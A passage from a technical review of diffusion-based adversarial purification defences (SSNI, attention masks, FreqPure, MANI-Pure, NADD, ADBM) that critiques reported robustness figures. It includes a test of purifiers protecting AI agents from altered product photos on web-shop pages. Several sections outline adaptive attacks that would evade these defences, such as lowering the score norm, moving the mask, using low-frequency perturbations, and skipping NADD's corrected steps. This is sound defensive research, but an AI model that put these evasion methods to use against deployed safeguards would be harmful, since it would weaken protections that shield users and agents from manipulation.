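The upper limit of 20 steps for the averaging came from the earlier detection method. It is the same for every image, and the team acknowledges that this may not be the best choice.

The team reports that the bias "will not significantly impact" performance, but in its own results the effect is larger than most of SSNI's gains in robust accuracy. With the S-shaped rule and WideResNet-28-10, raising b from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy from 55.27% to 59.18% and lowered standard accuracy from 94.34% to 92.97%. The paper doesn't name the purifier in this test, though the accuracies are closest to those of the eight-round schedule. If it was that schedule, SSNI without the bias was slightly less robust than the shared timesteps (56.05%), and the bias accounts for the whole gain. The entries for b = 15 and b = 20 are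 identical, including the spread over runs, so one of them is probably a copying error.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy peaked at 43.88% with a bias of b = 50, compared with 39.33% with no bias and 40.05% at b = 150, the largest bias tried. The defender has to find the right bias by searching against an attack, just as with a shared t*. With SSNI, less depends on t*, but the defender must also tune b and τ.

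SSNI adds more running time for larger images. On an A100 GPU, it added about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, increasing DiffPure's time from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds. On ImageNet, it added more than 5 seconds per image, increasing the time from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds, or by 61%. The paper calls this overhead lightweight, which describes the CIFAR-10 result better than the ImageNet result. An image noised to step 50 needs only half as many denoising steps as one noised to step 100, but the reported times show no such saving.

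### Attacks on the score norm

An attacker who knows SSNI can try to change the timestep as well as the classifier's answer. In the team's adaptive attack, each PGD iteration computes the timestep SSNI would give the current image, averages the gradient over 20 noise draws at that timestep, and updates the image. The attack computes the timestep only once per iteration because new noise draws hardly change the EPS norm.

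This attack avoids the easy mistake of targeting a purifier set to 100 steps when the real one uses 70 for that picture. But its objective contains only the classifier's error, so it doesn't reward a low score norm. The timestep is also a whole number, so ordinary gradients don't show how changing a pixel would alter it. The attack therefore adapts to the timestep but doesn't control it. As printed, the algorithm also computes the norm of a single score instead of the EPS norm that the defence uses, though this may just be loose notation.

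A more direct attack would add a penalty on the score norm to the objective, so that the attacker looks for perturbations that fool the classifier and also keep the norm low. In the table of timesteps, lowering the norm from μ + 60 to μ raises the share of a perturbation that survives along the low-variance direction from 9% to 25%. At μ − 20 it would be 50%. An attacker might get below μ by using some of the perturbation budget to smooth away the picture's faint texture, which probably contributes much of a clean picture's norm.

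The penalty restricts the attacker by ruling out many of the perturbations that fool classifiers most easily. The remaining perturbations are closer to natural variation, and purification is weak against them at any timestep. Only running the attack would show whether it gains more from the lower timestep than it loses from the restriction. None of the attacks in the SSNI paper deliberately lowers the norm, so the paper's robust accuracies are upper limits for one more reason than DiffPure's are.

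A defender could limit the damage by setting a minimum timestep. With a minimum of 50 steps, an attacker who defeats the estimate still has to get past DiffPure at half its usual timestep. This would sacrifice some of the gain in standard accuracy, since the images with the lowest norms would get more noise than SSNI now gives them.

An input-dependent noise level also invalidates the usual certificate (see the section on provable guarantees), so SSNI has no proof of robustness.

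### SSNI against a fixed timestep at equal clean accuracy

In late 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* provided the missing comparison. It tested SSNI with its published settings on the web-shop pages described in the previous section, against the same attacker, who did not know about the purifier. Before that test, the paper's version of SSNI got 72.3% standard accuracy on ImageNet pictures, close to the published 70.25%.

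To purify a whole page, the study cut it into overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, and SSNI set a timestep for each tile. The study chose a fixed timestep of 175 steps to match SSNI's clean accuracy. It also tested 48 steps, the average timestep SSNI had chosen on the attacked pages.

| Noise setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| SSNI | 90.5 | 56.7 |
| 175 steps everywhere | 90.5 | 75.0 |
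| 48 steps everywhere | 91.5 | 33.3 |

The fixed 175 steps kept 18.3 points more than SSNI, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 30.0. That comparison used only 60 attacked pages, but the difference was nearly the same, 17.9 points, on a separate set of 273 pages. SSNI added too little noise. With a second vision-language model, SSNI kept 30.0% and a fixed 200 steps kept 78.3%. The fixed 200 steps lost 1.5 points on clean pages, and SSNI lost none.

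SSNI beat the fixed 48 steps by 23.3 points, so varying the noise worked better than using the same average everywhere. This is probably because SSNI gave photographs more noise than the plain parts of the page. Clean product photos got about 78 steps, close to the 75 that the S-shaped rule gives an average clean picture when t* = 150 and b = 0. SSNI hadn't detected the attack, and the extra noise fell in the right place because this attacker happened to alter a photo.

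The attack barely changed the estimate. When the study added a smooth, low-frequency perturbation that a person could see, SSNI's timestep for the altered photo rose only from 78.5 to 79.3. The Gaussian example predicts this, because a change along high-variance directions hardly affects the score.

SSNI did better under other conditions. When the altered photo went through typical web processing (shrinking, JPEG compression and enlarging) before purification, SSNI kept 88.3%, compared with 91.7% for a fixed 200 steps. On photographs containing text, with an attack of 8/255, SSNI kept 84.7%, compared with 87.6% for a purifier that varies the noise across the image and 22.8% without any defence. SSNI lowered clean accuracy on those photographs by only 2.8 points. The estimate may therefore be adequate against small attacks, for which the team designed it.

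An attacker who optimised through the whole defence reduced SSNI's accuracy on the shop pages from 45% to 30%, but this test covered only 20 pages, and the interval for the 30% figure runs from 10% to 50%.

These tests cover one kind of input and mostly an attacker who doesn't know the defence, so they don't show that SSNI's gains on CIFAR-10 would disappear in a matched comparison. They do show that a per-image rule has to beat the fixed timestep that loses the same amount of clean accuracy. The published tables compare it with a fixed timestep that loses more.

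### Other rules that read the noise level from the input

*Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) adjusted the noise level for each sample before SSNI, which Yuhao Sun's team calls the first attempt to do so. The team's claim may still be right for image classifiers, since Ada3Diff purifies point clouds, which are sets of points that a 3D sensor records on an object's surface. Ada3Diff fits a plane through each point's nearest neighbours and measures the point's distance from that plane. The average distance estimates how much an attacker has scattered the points. Thresholds taken from clean shapes turn this estimate into a timestep, and the defence repeats the process over several rounds.

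On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, Ada3Diff had 88.4% accuracy on clean shapes, compared with 86.4% for DiffPure with a fixed timestep. It was also 0.5 to 3.1 points more accurate against each of the seven attacks tested. For example, it had 85.4% accuracy against AOF, the attack that displaced the points most, compared with 83.6% for DiffPure. DiffPure lost less than 3 points to six of the seven attacks, so the attacks probably targeted the classifier without purification. Some of Ada3Diff's gain may also come from the repeated rounds.

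Ada3Diff gets its signal from the planes, without relying on a diffusion model, but an attacker can avoid this signal too. Moving points along the surface instead of away from it keeps the distances small, so the defence adds little noise. Zhang and Zhou's team intends this, because they reason that such attacks distort the shape less and need less noise. They assume that a small distortion does little harm, and an attacker who knows the rule would look for small distortions that do a lot.

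DiffCAP, a purifier for vision-language models, sets the noise level with a stopping rule on the picture's embedding, the list of numbers a vision model uses to summarise it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* first reproduced DiffCAP's published results on ordinary pictures, where DiffCAP kept 80.5% accuracy under a 4/255 attack and 83.1% without one. On the attacked shop pages, DiffCAP kept only 30.0%, about the same as the 28.3% for JPEG compression with an equal loss of clean accuracy. The best of five versions of the rule, one of which used the agent's own vision network, kept 35.0%. DiffCAP lost almost no clean accuracy in these tests, which suggests that, like SSNI, it stopped too early.

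*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) also adapts the amount of cleaning to each picture. It cleans pictures for use with the image generator Stable Diffusion by optimising each one instead of noising it once. It stops optimising a picture when its loss reaches a threshold, so clean pictures take little time and heavily attacked ones get many rounds. This rule sets the amount of optimisation rather than a timestep, and its main purpose is to save computation on collections of clean and attacked pictures. It has the same weakness as SSNI, since a picture attacked in a way that keeps the loss low would get little cleaning.

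*MANI-Pure* describes SSNI, DiffCAP and similar strategies as "largely fixed or heuristic". This description fits SSNI, whose network supplies only the norm, while people chose the curve, its temperature and its bias by hand. The whole rule could in principle be learned. For speech, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to generate noise suited to each recording, which makes the denoiser optional. However, a learned rule needs attacked examples to train on, which would make purification less independent of any particular attack.

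## Different amounts of noise in different parts of an image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* chooses a timestep for each image but adds the same amount of noise to every pixel. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) vary the noise within the image. They argue that the usual conflict over t* is milder when the noise is set separately for each region, because a classifier relies on some regions far more than others and a perturbation does most of its harm there. Their purifier therefore adds a lot of noise to those regions and little to the rest. Two later methods instead treat coarse and fine detail differently. All three beat a shared timestep in published tests, but the attacks in those tests did not try to exploit how the defences choose what to protect.

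### Choosing the regions

A classifier such as WideResNet-28-10 processes a picture in four blocks of layers. Each block produces a stack of grids of numbers, called activations, which measure how strongly the block responds at each position. Pei and colleagues merge a block's grids into one by raising the absolute activations to a power p, summing them and taking the p-th root. They enlarge the result to the size of the picture, normalise it, and mark every pixel whose value exceeds a threshold τ. The attention mask is the set of pixels marked for at least one block. Computing it takes one pass through the classifier.

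The normalisation formula printed in the paper is a spatial softmax, which makes the values sum to 1 over the whole picture. At most one pixel per block could then exceed the paper's preferred τ of about 0.8, so the experiments presumably scaled the maps differently.

The purifier uses a larger timestep for pixels inside the mask than for those outside it. On CIFAR-10, the best timesteps were 0.2 inside and 0.05 outside, compared with DiffPure's 0.1. On the linear schedule, 0.2 and 0.05 correspond to noise levels σ of 0.72 and 0.17. On ImageNet, the best timesteps were 0.4 inside and 0.2 outside. For the cat thumbnail from the first section, the purifier might use 0.2 for the face and 0.05 for the grass around it.

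### Denoising a picture with two noise levels

The denoising network takes a single step number and was trained to clean images with the same amount of noise everywhere, so it cannot directly process an image whose noise level varies across it. The reverse process therefore has two stages.

The first stage runs from the larger timestep down to the smaller one. At each step, the network denoises the whole picture, but the purifier keeps the result only inside the mask. Outside the mask, it uses the original input with fresh noise added at the level of the current step, so the combined picture has the same noise level everywhere, as the network requires. In the second stage, which starts at the smaller timestep, the purifier stops replacing the background and denoises the whole picture in the ordinary way. The background therefore goes through only the light noising, although the network uses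 noisier copies of it as context for rebuilding the masked region.

The first stage is a form of inpainting, in which a diffusion model fills a hole in an image to match its surroundings. The paper's formula for combining the two parts reverses the mask, so as printed it keeps the background from the network and the important region from the input, the opposite of what the text describes.

Because the purifier replaces the background at every step, the background never adapts to what the network is generating. Pei and colleagues found that the rebuilt region matched the neighbouring texture but was semantically wrong. An earlier inpainting method fixes this by adding one step of noise to the combined picture and denoising it again, about 20 times at every timestep. Pei and colleagues replace these repetitions with a single pass that adds several steps' worth of noise at once and removes it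 in one DDIM step. Adding 10 steps' worth was enough to make the region fit.

The jump needs only one extra network call per timestep. In a test on one CIFAR-10 picture with 10 denoising steps, it cut the running time from 64 seconds to 7 and the graphics memory from 27.4 GB to 3.4 GB. The saving also makes the defence easier to test, because an attacker must store every network call to compute exact gradients.

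### Comparison with a shared timestep

Pei and colleagues used Lee and Kim's PGD+EOT test with surrogate gradients and ran 20 iterations instead of 200 on ImageNet. The caption of their ImageNet table gives the perturbation budget as 8/255, but it is almost certainly 4/255, because the same baseline figures appear elsewhere with that budget.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Noise setting | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
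|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Shared t* = 0.2 | 73.96 | 40.63 |
| | Shared t* = 0.3 | 72.85 | 48.24 |
| | Shared t* = 0.4 | 61.71 | 41.67 |
| | Attention mask, 0.4 and 0.2 | 74.51 | 60.06 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | Shared t* = 0.2 | 92.57 | 35.54 |
| | Shared t* = 0.3 | 85.74 | 45.12 |
| | Shared t* = 0.4 | 73.63 | 43.55 |
| | Attention mask | 90.04 | 62.50 |

On ImageNet, the mask gave 19 points more robust accuracy than a shared timestep with about the same standard accuracy, a kind of comparison that the SSNI paper lacks. The mask beat the best shared timestep in robust accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet and 17 points on SVHN.

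On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 with the mask reached 93.16% standard and 59.38% robust accuracy. The paper lists DiffPure's robust accuracy as 56.84%, ten points above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured. This is probably a copying error, since the standard accuracy beside it is Lee and Kim's. With their figure, the mask's gain over DiffPure is about 12.5 points instead of 2.5. The gain over Lee and Kim's eight-round schedule is 3.6 points. Against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, robust accuracy was 87.11% with the mask and 79.45% with DiffPure.

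Some of these gains may have other causes. The mask defence averages the classifier's scores over several purified copies, which helps standard accuracy at large timesteps, while DiffPure classifies only one copy. The ImageNet baselines are also far higher than Lee and Kim's at the same timestep, even in standard accuracy (73.96% against 64.80% at t* = 0.2), so the two set-ups must differ in more than the attack.

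The robust accuracies are probably also too high in absolute terms. With the mask, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.45% under AutoAttack, 21 points higher than under PGD+EOT, so results vary widely with the attack. *FlowPure* (2025) tested purifiers against an attack that resubmits each picture ten times. None kept more than 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all fell below 17% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

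### Noising the part that carries the label

The mask adds the most noise to the regions a classifier relies on, which are usually the ones that identify the object. In the one-number Gaussian example, a feature with variance 0.1 keeps 46% of its strength at t* = 0.1 but 16% at t* = 0.2. By this reasoning, the mask should lower standard accuracy.

According to the paper, the lightly noised surroundings guide the reconstruction. The ImageNet results support this, since noising the masked region to 0.4 didn't measurably lower standard accuracy, whereas noising the whole image to 0.4 lowered it by 12 points. A dog's body and the lawn around it are good clues to what its head should look like. Surroundings help less when they contain little information about the object. The wall around a house number doesn't reveal the digit, and on SVHN standard accuracy was 5.5 points lower with the mask than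 with the eight-round schedule.

It is unclear how much the position of the mask matters. Raising τ shrinks the mask. As τ rose, standard accuracy increased steadily, while robust accuracy was highest near τ = 0.8. When Pei and colleagues left out one of the four blocks at a time, robust accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points. They conclude that every block is needed, but differences this small could be chance on 512 images. A better test would be to put a mask of the same size in a random place. If that worked nearly as well, the gain would come from having a lightly noised part of the image to guide the rest, and would depend little on the classifier's attention.

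### A mask computed from the attacked picture

The defender has only the attacked image, so the attacker influences the mask. This is less of a problem if the attacker doesn't take the mask into account, because the map then shows which regions the fooled classifier relies on, and the heavy noise falls on the part of the attack that works. But the classifier makes its decision on the purified image, where it may rely on other regions that received only light noise.

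Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can perturb the background without having to perturb the rest of the image less. On CIFAR-10, if the mask covers 30% of the pixels, the perturbation outside it can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 × √0.7 = 1.46, where 1.74 is the maximum for the whole image. Purification at t* = 0.05 keeps a quarter of a change along a direction in which the data have variance 0.01, and three quarters of a change along one with variance 0.1.

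An attacker could also try to move the mask. Ordinary gradients don't help with this, as with SSNI's whole-number timestep, because a tiny change to the input almost never moves a pixel across the threshold. The attacker could replace the threshold with a smooth curve when computing gradients, and add a term to the attack objective that rewards low activations over the object. The published attacks include no such term, and the paper does not measure how much an attack changes the mask.

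The smaller timestep limits the damage. If the attacker emptied the mask, the ImageNet defence would become a purifier with a shared t* of 0.2, which kept 40.63% in the paper's test. The CIFAR-10 defence would fall back to 0.05, half of DiffPure's setting. A defender worried about this could raise the smaller timestep, though this would lower standard accuracy somewhat.

### Treating coarse and fine detail differently

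An image can also be split by frequency. The Fourier transform writes it as a sum of waves, from broad gradients across the whole frame (low frequencies) to changes between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which sets its position. In natural images, the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, propose FreqPure, which adds noise uniformly but protects the low frequencies while denoising. At each reverse step, FreqPure replaces the low-frequency amplitudes in the network's estimate of the clean picture with the input's, and keeps the estimate's low-frequency phases within 0.2 radians of the input's. On a 32 by 32 picture, the best settings protect only 25 of the 1,024 amplitudes and 9 of the phases in each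 colour channel.

The theoretical argument for FreqPure rests on the fact that uniform noise disturbs every frequency, and disturbs it more as t* grows. But the disturbance has about the same absolute size at every frequency, so it matters least for low frequencies, which are the strongest. In the Gaussian example, an ordinary purifier at t* = 0.1 already keeps 90% of a feature with variance 1. FreqPure recovers the other 10% for a few components.

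*MANI-Pure* changes the forward process as well. It divides the input's spectrum into eight bands and computes the average amplitude M of each. It gives each band a weight of about 1/M^γ, so low-amplitude bands get large weights. Values of γ between 1.6 and 1.8 work best. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map over the pixels, and the purifier multiplies its Gaussian noise by this map. The method then denoises with FreqPure.

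As printed, the procedure in *MANI-Pure* does not aim noise at weak frequencies, because independent noise has the same expected power at every frequency, even when its strength varies from pixel to pixel. The band weights also contain no phases, so the map cannot show where in the image the fragile detail lies. The code may differ from the formulas. Unlike the attention-mask method, *MANI-Pure* has no first stage to even out the noise before the image enters the network, so some pixels have a noise level that doesn't match the step number.

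### Do attacks sit in the weak high frequencies?

Both methods rest on the claim that adversarial perturbations mostly affect high frequencies. Pei and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet images with PGD and AutoAttack at several budgets, using five classifiers, and compared the spectra before and after the attacks. The relative change in amplitude and the change in phase both rose almost steadily with frequency.

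Their measurement would show larger relative changes at high frequencies even if the perturbation were spread evenly over all frequencies, because they divide each change by the picture's own amplitude, which they say falls at least with the square of the frequency. An equal change at ten times the frequency would then be at least a hundred times as large in relative terms. The measurement supports the claim FreqPure relies on, that attacks leave the strong low frequencies relatively intact, but it doesn't show that the perturbation itself is concentrated in high frequencies.

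*MANI-Pure* gives more direct evidence by plotting the spectra of the perturbations. Common attacks put most of their strength into high frequencies, in proportions that vary by attack. The paper also reports that its noise is closer to adversarial noise than uniform noise is, with a KL divergence of 0.16 compared with 0.50.

The frequencies an attack emphasises depend on the classifier, however. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found that, on CIFAR-10, PGD emphasises high frequencies less when it targets an adversarially trained classifier or one built on a diffusion model's internal features. A purifier puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier, so an attacker who knows the defence may well favour lower frequencies too.

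FreqPure seems especially vulnerable to the low-frequency attacks that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% in *TARO*, because it copies the input's lowest-frequency amplitudes into the result. Shifting the brightness of every pixel by 8/255 changes only the lowest frequency and has the maximum ℓ2 length of 1.74. This shift probably wouldn't fool a classifier, but an attacker could search the other protected components for a combination that would. Neither frequency paper tests an attack restricted to low frequencies.

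*TARO* takes nearly the opposite approach. It repeatedly adjusts the image towards a mixture of two or three denoised versions, one from heavy noise and the others from lighter noise. The version from heavy noise supplies the broad structure, on the reasoning that heavy noise leaves less of the attack in it, and the versions from lighter noise restore the detail. *TARO* also finds that ℓ2 attacks are harder to remove than ℓ∞ attacks and attributes this to their smoother distortions.

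### How much the frequency methods gain

FreqPure's results under PGD+EOT are almost the same as the attention mask's. FreqPure had 92.19% standard and 59.39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, and 71.88% and 59.77% on ImageNet. The attention mask's standard accuracy was 1.0 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points higher on ImageNet.

In an ablation under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 71.68% with neither of FreqPure's two parts, 77.35% with the amplitude replacement alone and 76.17% with the phase limit alone. Using both parts also gave 77.35%, but raised standard accuracy from 89.07% to 92.19%. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to compute fast, accurate gradients for their defence, which makes its robustness difficult to judge.

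The noise weighting in *MANI-Pure* adds much less than FreqPure does. The paper's ablation uses CIFAR-10 and the image classifier from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

| Noise weighting | FreqPure | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD+EOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 86.52 | 85.55 |
| Yes | No | 87.30 | 86.33 |
| No | Yes | 91.77 | 90.17 |
| Yes | Yes | 94.14 | 91.02 |

On its own, the weighting raised standard and robust accuracy by 0.78 percentage points each, or four images out of 512. Added to FreqPure, it raised standard accuracy by 2.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.85. It also helped slightly with each of the four purifiers in the paper, though all four comparisons used the same dataset.

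The attack hardly tested these defences. It ran for only 10 iterations and lowered the unmodified purifier's accuracy from 86.52% to 85.55%, a difference of about five images. The paper justifies using 10 iterations by showing that more barely changed the result. But accuracy would also level off if the attacker's gradients were poor, as they were in the 2022 tests of DiffPure.

With WideResNet-28-10, *MANI-Pure* reports 61.32% against 59.39% for FreqPure, but the FreqPure figure matches the one in FreqPure's own paper, where the attack ran for 200 iterations. The abstract also claims the top robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying, because adaptive attacks frequently break them, so the claim can only be a comparison with the leaderboard's published figures.

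The best evidence for varying the noise within an image is the ImageNet comparison at equal standard accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues instead raise the noise across the whole image and rely on a correction during denoising to preserve the content.

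## Adding more noise and correcting the denoiser

A heavily noised picture loses its content because the denoiser must invent whatever the noise hid. Defenders could add more noise if denoising made fewer mistakes. In their defence, NADD, Nguyen and colleagues try to reduce these mistakes by pulling the picture back towards the input during denoising. *ADBM* retrains the denoiser on attacked pictures, and Zhang and colleagues replace the single timestep with many noise levels.

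### Steering the output towards the input

GDMP used the input as a guide years before NADD. At each reverse step, it measures how much the picture differs from the input and shifts the picture slightly to reduce the difference. The difference can be measured by the mean squared error (MSE) between pixel values or by SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with each measure and with no guidance.

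| Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust, BPDA | Robust, PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| MSE | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

SSIM guidance raises standard accuracy by 6 points. Robust accuracy appears to drop very little under BPDA, but it drops by 31.6 points under PGD+EOT. BPDA doesn't reveal this drop because its gradients skip the purifier and so contain no information about the guidance. If all mistakes are equally bad, SSIM guidance is worthwhile only when fewer than about 16% of pictures are attacked, since 6.05/(6.05 + 31.56) = 0.16.

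*ADBM* reports the same pattern with full gradients and a larger classifier. Adding input guidance to DiffPure raised standard accuracy from 92.5% to 93.16% but lowered robust accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack from 42.2% to 22.07%.

Guidance pulls the result towards the input, which is the clean picture plus the perturbation, so it restores some of both. Suppose guidance produces a blend of w parts input and 1 − w parts ordinary purified picture. If purification alone leaves a share s of the perturbation, the blend contains a share s + w(1 − s). In the one-number Gaussian example at t* = 0.1, s is 8% along a direction with data variance 0.01. Blending raises that to 31% with w = 0.25 and 54% with w = 0.5. The picture's fine detail comes back in the same proportion, which explains why standard accuracy improves.

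### How NADD works

Nguyen and colleagues attribute GDMP's weakness to pushing the output too close to the attacked input. They want the distance between the purified image and the input to fall between a minimum, κ_min, and a maximum, κ_max, which they call the ring proximity condition. An image closer than κ_min would contain the perturbation again, and one farther than κ_max might show a different class.

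NADD uses EDM, a type of diffusion model that adds noise without scaling down the image, so the noise level σ also serves as the timestep. Its forward process adds far more noise than DiffPure's.

| Test | DiffPure's σ | NADD's forward σ (t* on the linear schedule) | σ at which NADD's correction stops (t* on the linear schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 16 (0.74) | 0.585 (0.17) |
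| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.26 | 16 (0.74) | 0.434 (0.13) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.52 | 2.0 (0.40) | 0.780 (0.21) |

On CIFAR-10, the forward noise in the ℓ∞ test is 47 times DiffPure's. On ImageNet it is about four times DiffPure's, though the two noise levels may not be on the same scale, because the EDM2 model that Nguyen and colleagues name for ImageNet ordinarily works on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels.

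After noising the input, NADD sets up a target for the reverse process. The target is the input plus a random change, with a length drawn between 0.75 and 1.0 and a direction drawn at random. At each reverse step, NADD combines the denoiser's result with this target:

new picture = (1 − w) · ordinary reverse step + w · target.

Nguyen and colleagues write the update as a mixture of two slopes, which multiplies out to this. The weight is approximately

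w = (σ/σ_max)^β,

where σ_max is the model's largest noise level. Below the stopping level in the last column of the table, w is zero and the denoiser works alone.

NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising. Before each step, it raises the noise level in the copy of the picture given to the network, by about 5% when there are 38 steps. This requires fresh noise with a standard deviation of about a third of the current σ. In the Gaussian example, the fraction of a perturbation left by a deterministic reverse process is the square root of the fraction left by a random one, so a perturbation that a random sampler reduces to 8% would still be at 28%. Fresh noise makes the sampler more like the random one. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding more of it raised robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and lowered standard accuracy. Against ℓ2 attacks, the gain was smaller and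 soon reversed as the noise increased.

### The correction removes the extra noise

The exponent β is only 0.03 in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test and 0.01 in the other two, so w is always close to 1. With EDM's usual σ_max of 80, w falls from about 0.95 at the start of the ℓ∞ test to 0.86 just before the correction stops. On ImageNet it stays above 0.95. NADD therefore replaces most of the picture with a near-copy of the input at every corrected step.

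With EDM's usual spacing of noise levels, the first corrected step cuts the noise in the picture from 16 to about 0.7, and the second cuts it to about 0.03. After roughly a dozen more corrected steps, the picture almost exactly matches the target, which is the attacked input with a random change of about 0.016 per pixel value. The attack changes each value by up to 0.063.

The ring does not help much either. A full-strength ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 has length 3.5 on the model's pixel scale, so a target at most 1.0 from the attacked picture is still much closer to that picture than to the clean one. The random change also has an arbitrary direction in 3,072 dimensions, so it cancels almost none of the perturbation.

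If the code follows the printed formulas, nearly all the purification happens after the correction stops. The denoiser then receives an image with little noise but is run as if σ were 0.585, so it smooths away detail. This stopping level is the real counterpart of t*. On the linear schedule it corresponds to about 170 steps for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, near the 200 steps at which Lee and Kim found the highest robust accuracy for an ordinary purifier.

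The ablations fit this reading. Nguyen and colleagues varied the forward noise from 0.5 to 32 and found that standard accuracy hardly changed, although σ = 32 should erase a thumbnail-sized image. When they let the correction run to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, which they attribute to the diffusion model reconstructing the perturbation. GDMP fails in the same way, but less severely. NADD avoids this failure only by stopping the correction early.

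Raising the stopping level involved the usual trade-off, lowering standard accuracy and increasing robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. Robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks peaked at 0.434. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a level that keeps standard accuracy above 90% and choose a different one for each kind of attack, as Nie and colleagues did with t*.

Robust accuracy rose with the forward noise up to σ = 16 and then fell, which is unexpected because the correction should remove noise that heavy. At the low end of the range, the forward noise is below the stopping level, so the correction never starts, which may explain part of the rise. Nguyen and colleagues also conjecture that heavy noise helps in "deceiving white-box attacks" that rely on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, some of the gain comes from making the attacker's gradients less useful, and a better attack could remove that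 gain.

NADD comes with a theorem that the corrected picture lands in the ring, but the theorem does not cover the settings NADD uses. With 38 steps, the guarantee about the inner edge needs κ_min below about 0.005, and NADD uses 0.75. Even with κ_min that small, the guaranteed chance of being outside the inner edge is only 0.5%. The guarantee about the outer edge relies on a bound for the size of a single Gaussian number, but the noise in a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 such numbers, and its length is typically 55 times the size of one.

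### How NADD held up under attack

Nguyen and colleagues ran PGD+EOT with 20 noise draws, for 200 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and also ran AutoAttack. These CIFAR-10 results use WideResNet-28-10. The figures for the other two defences come from Lee and Kim.

| Attack | Defence | Standard | PGD+EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| | Eight rounds | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 |
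| | NADD | 90.22 | 59.52 | 71.09 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | DiffPure | 91.41 | 79.45 | 81.70 |
| | Eight rounds | 90.16 | 83.59 | 86.48 |
| | NADD | 93.26 | 85.30 | 81.03 |

NADD beat the eight-round schedule by 3.7 points against the ℓ∞ attack, or about 19 of 512 images. The standard error of that difference is about 3.1 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The ℓ2 rows are less favourable to NADD than they look. AutoAttack is normally the weaker attack on a diffusion purifier, but it lowered NADD's accuracy by 4 points more than PGD+EOT did, which suggests that PGD+EOT did not find the worst perturbations for NADD. If we take the lower figure for each defence, NADD's accuracy is 81.03%, below the 83.59% for the eight rounds. With WideResNet-70-16, NADD's lower figure is 82.15%, also below DiffPure's 82.97%.

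The gradients used to attack NADD seem to be accurate. EDM needs fewer than 38 steps, few enough to differentiate through the whole defence, and Nguyen and colleagues report doing so. The DiffPure and eight-round figures come from attacks that used shortened surrogates, so NADD was tested with a more exact attack than its competitors. But an exact gradient through heavy random noise can still be of little use to an attacker, and Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed around the correction to future work.

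The formulas suggest one such attack. The corrected steps end close to the input whatever noise the forward process draws, so an attacker could skip them, start the reverse process from the input at σ = 0.585, and optimise through the remaining steps only. That chain is shorter and much less noisy, and a perturbation that works on it should also work on the full defence. The 59.52% figure is a weak upper limit until someone runs an attack of this kind.

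On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 76.23% standard accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy against the 4/255 attack with a ResNet-50. They call the robust figure a new record and attribute it to AutoAttack. Lee and Kim used PGD to measure the figures it beats, including 42.15% for the eight rounds and 39.11% for adversarial training. If NADD's figure comes from AutoAttack, it was measured under a stronger attack than the others. If the table heading is wrong and the figure comes from PGD, the lead is 2 points, or about 11 images. Pei and colleagues had already reported 60.06% for their attention mask, though in a different set-up.

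The standard accuracy is also surprisingly high, given that an undefended ResNet-50 usually scores about 76% on ImageNet. Purification that doesn't lower accuracy on clean images has probably changed them very little.

NADD took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA H100, using 29 steps. On the same hardware, DiffPure took 4.13 seconds and the eight-round schedule took 46.98. NADD was therefore about four times as fast as DiffPure and 43 times as fast as the eight-round schedule, though Nguyen and colleagues report the second figure as 47. An appendix lists 2.5 seconds for a setting of 20 and 5.8 seconds for a setting of 50. If those settings are step counts, 29 steps should take about 3.5 seconds, not 1.08. The time saved comes from taking fewer steps, which a defender can also do with DDIM and no correction.

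### Training the denoiser on attacked pictures

DiffPure's denoiser learned only from clean pictures, but at t* = 0.1 a noised attacked picture can still differ clearly from a noised clean one. *ADBM* (adversarial diffusion bridge model) leaves t* unchanged and trains the denoiser to start from noised attacked pictures.

The training follows a path, called a bridge, from the noised attacked picture to the clean original. At the start of the reverse process the picture on this path contains the whole perturbation a, and at the end it contains none. The defender never sees a, so the team chose the path so that no reverse step needs to know it. Their formula simplifies to a short rule. At step t, the share of the perturbation still in the picture is

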